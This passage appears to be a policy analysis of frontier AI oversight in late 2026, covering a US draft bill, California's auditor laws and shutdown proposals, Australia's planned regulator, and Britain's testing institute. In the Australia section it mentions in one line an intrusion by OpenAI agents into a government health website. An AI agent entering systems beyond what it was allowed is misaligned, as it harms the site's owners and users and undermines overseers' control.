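In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft that would have fixed this, the Great American AI Act. It would require every frontier developer to hire independent verification organisations, outside bodies licensed by CAISI, for regular audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that these organisations would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate, and recommend changes if they weren't. The draft did not force companies to follow this advice, but one of Trahan's aides said the final bill would.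 The bill would also give CAISI $100 million a year, more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's income.

In exchange, the draft would block state laws on AI model development for three years, so states could not strengthen their own rules on frontier safety. House Democrats had signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical, so Transformer doubted that the bill would advance.

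California already has two new laws on outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies in September to fast-track both. On 18 November he released recommendations for going further, with advice from a group that included the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. Random Length News lists the main ones:

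- The state should set baseline standards, and companies should undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment.
- Companies should report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down a dangerous model, which the state could order in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

These recommendations are not yet law. The various measures would give an auditor quite different jobs:

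| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What an outside auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Whether a company's internal controls work |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed | Whether a company follows its own framework |
| California AB 1405 | Signed | Whether models comply with state law |
| California SB 813 | Signed | Models' safety and risk |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations | Whether companies meet standards the state has set |
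| Great American AI Act | Released as a draft in June | Whether a company's precautions are adequate |

The jobs near the bottom of the table create the most demand for a voluntary forum's work. An auditor who has to decide whether precautions are adequate needs reliable tests and some agreement on what counts as a dangerous result, and the forum's members have been working on both. But the laws also compete with the Standards Authority's plan to qualify auditors. A place on the authority's private list would be worth much less if auditors had to be on California's registry or hold a federal licence to do the legally required work.

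It may be hard to fill any of these lists with independent people. One person who worked on the Carnegie report is at Transluce, which assesses OpenAI's models. Another has since moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are unsurprising in a small field and don't show that the report is biased, but they suggest that a registry will need rules about how soon auditors can take jobs with companies they have audited.

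### Australia's plan for a regulator

Australia's government went further than the American federal government on 10 November, when it announced that it would legislate compulsory protections for every frontier AI company operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for these companies: securing their models, managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluations, rapidly notifying the government of incidents, publishing their safety frameworks and adapting to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise.

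The government has not yet published a draft bill or a starting date. It also has not decided which companies count as frontier developers, what an evaluation involves or what "rapidly" means.

The plan followed a review of the OpenAI agents' intrusion into a government health website. The government accepted the review's 18 recommendations, including one to explore "limited use" protections, which restrict when officials can use a company's voluntary disclosures against it in enforcement. In October, a parliamentary committee had also recommended expanding such protections. These protections are close to the safe harbour that GovAI and IAPS wanted, but the prime minister didn't mention them when announcing the six duties.

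The omission also matters to a forum, because a company's warning to its rivals could become evidence in a penalty case. Australia would have to decide whether any protection for reports to the regulator also covers what a company tells its rivals.

### Britain as a convener

Britain has mostly asked AI developers to cooperate instead of requiring them to. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the country's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it has no legal power to demand access and depends on developers' goodwill.

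Goodwill was not enough to guarantee British testers access to new models in September, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them pending an American review. The institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By 11 October Washington had reportedly reversed its request. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said a country relying on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

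Also on 12 October, the AI Security Institute offered to help developers establish best practice for building frontier models safely. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes this as a contribution to an industry-wide effort that could later inform formal standards, and says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The institute has three years of experience testing many companies' models, which no single developer has. It also has no product to sell, so developers should find its suggestions easier to accept than a rival's.

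A committee of MPs wanted much more than this. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no legal right to examine models, no independent verification of safety claims, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous development. A select committee can only make recommendations, so none of this binds developers unless the government acts on it.

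A right to examine models would have only partly helped the institute in September. It could have stopped a developer from refusing access because testing was inconvenient. But if the US government had forbidden the developer to share a model, the developer would have had to break one country's rules or delay its British release.

Britain's other effort was much vaguer. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and on 4 December the charity that ran the later discussions published ten Dumfries House Principles. Under these principles, AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, according to LBC's *King warns 'little time to lose' to protect humanity from AI threats*. The principles also require human control.

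LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation's own announcement, names them only as participants and says the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The participants included Microsoft and Amazon, which had not signed the White House accord.

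An auditor is unlikely to mark a company down for failing to share AI's burdens fairly. The meetings may have been more useful than the text, since they gave rivals and officials a reason to keep talking. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to secure a global agreement on AI at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

### Whether law strengthens voluntary bodies or replaces them

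One view is that voluntary bodies only become serious when companies expect a law, because companies then have a reason to agree on workable standards before somebody else writes worse ones, and the law later makes those standards enforceable. The best evidence for this from late 2026 is OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, so government pressure seems to have contributed to a real change.

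However, this pressure came from a president who opposed new safety rules, so it isn't quite a threat of law. The White House's dates are even weaker evidence. They came two weeks after California's recommendations and three weeks after Australia's plan, but officials had other reasons to meet the companies. One topic at the meeting was whether recent AI discoveries threatened the encryption that protects computer systems.

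Voluntary schemes may also prepare the way for compulsory ones. In June Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) presents this as a continuation of the promises President Biden obtained in 2023. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the order, complained in a post quoted by Transformer that it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime".

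The opposing view is that voluntary bodies delay law by giving politicians a reason to wait. Trump's remark that companies should police themselves fits this view well. So do the actions of Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who reportedly opposed the draft order for a standards body in the summer and then signed the accord in September. They may have accepted the accord because it has no penalties.

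But it is hard to find a law that the accord delayed. The Great American AI Act was already in trouble in June, and Trump had rejected new safety rules before anyone signed the accord. California, Australia and the British committee all called for compulsory rules within eight weeks of the signing. Newsom's announcement contrasted California's plans with Washington's decision to leave companies to police themselves, so a voluntary scheme seems to have given California an argument for acting.

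A forum might instead lose its purpose once laws cover its work. Something like this happened to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, as government rules gradually came to cover most of its activities. The risk is greater for the planned Standards Authority than for the Frontier Model Forum. Governments are already proposing to take over three of the Authority's four intended jobs: writing standards, approving auditors and setting rules for reporting incidents. No government has proposed to run a confidential channel for rivals to warn one another about flaws they only partly understand, and a regulator would be badly placed to run one.

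Law could also give the authority a new job. Suppose four governments each require a three-week evaluation of every new model, one after another. A developer would spend twelve weeks on largely repetitive tests, and models go out of date within months. If all four governments accepted a single evaluation to a common standard, testing would take three weeks. Each government would first have to trust a test it did not run, which would be easier if its own institute had helped design it.
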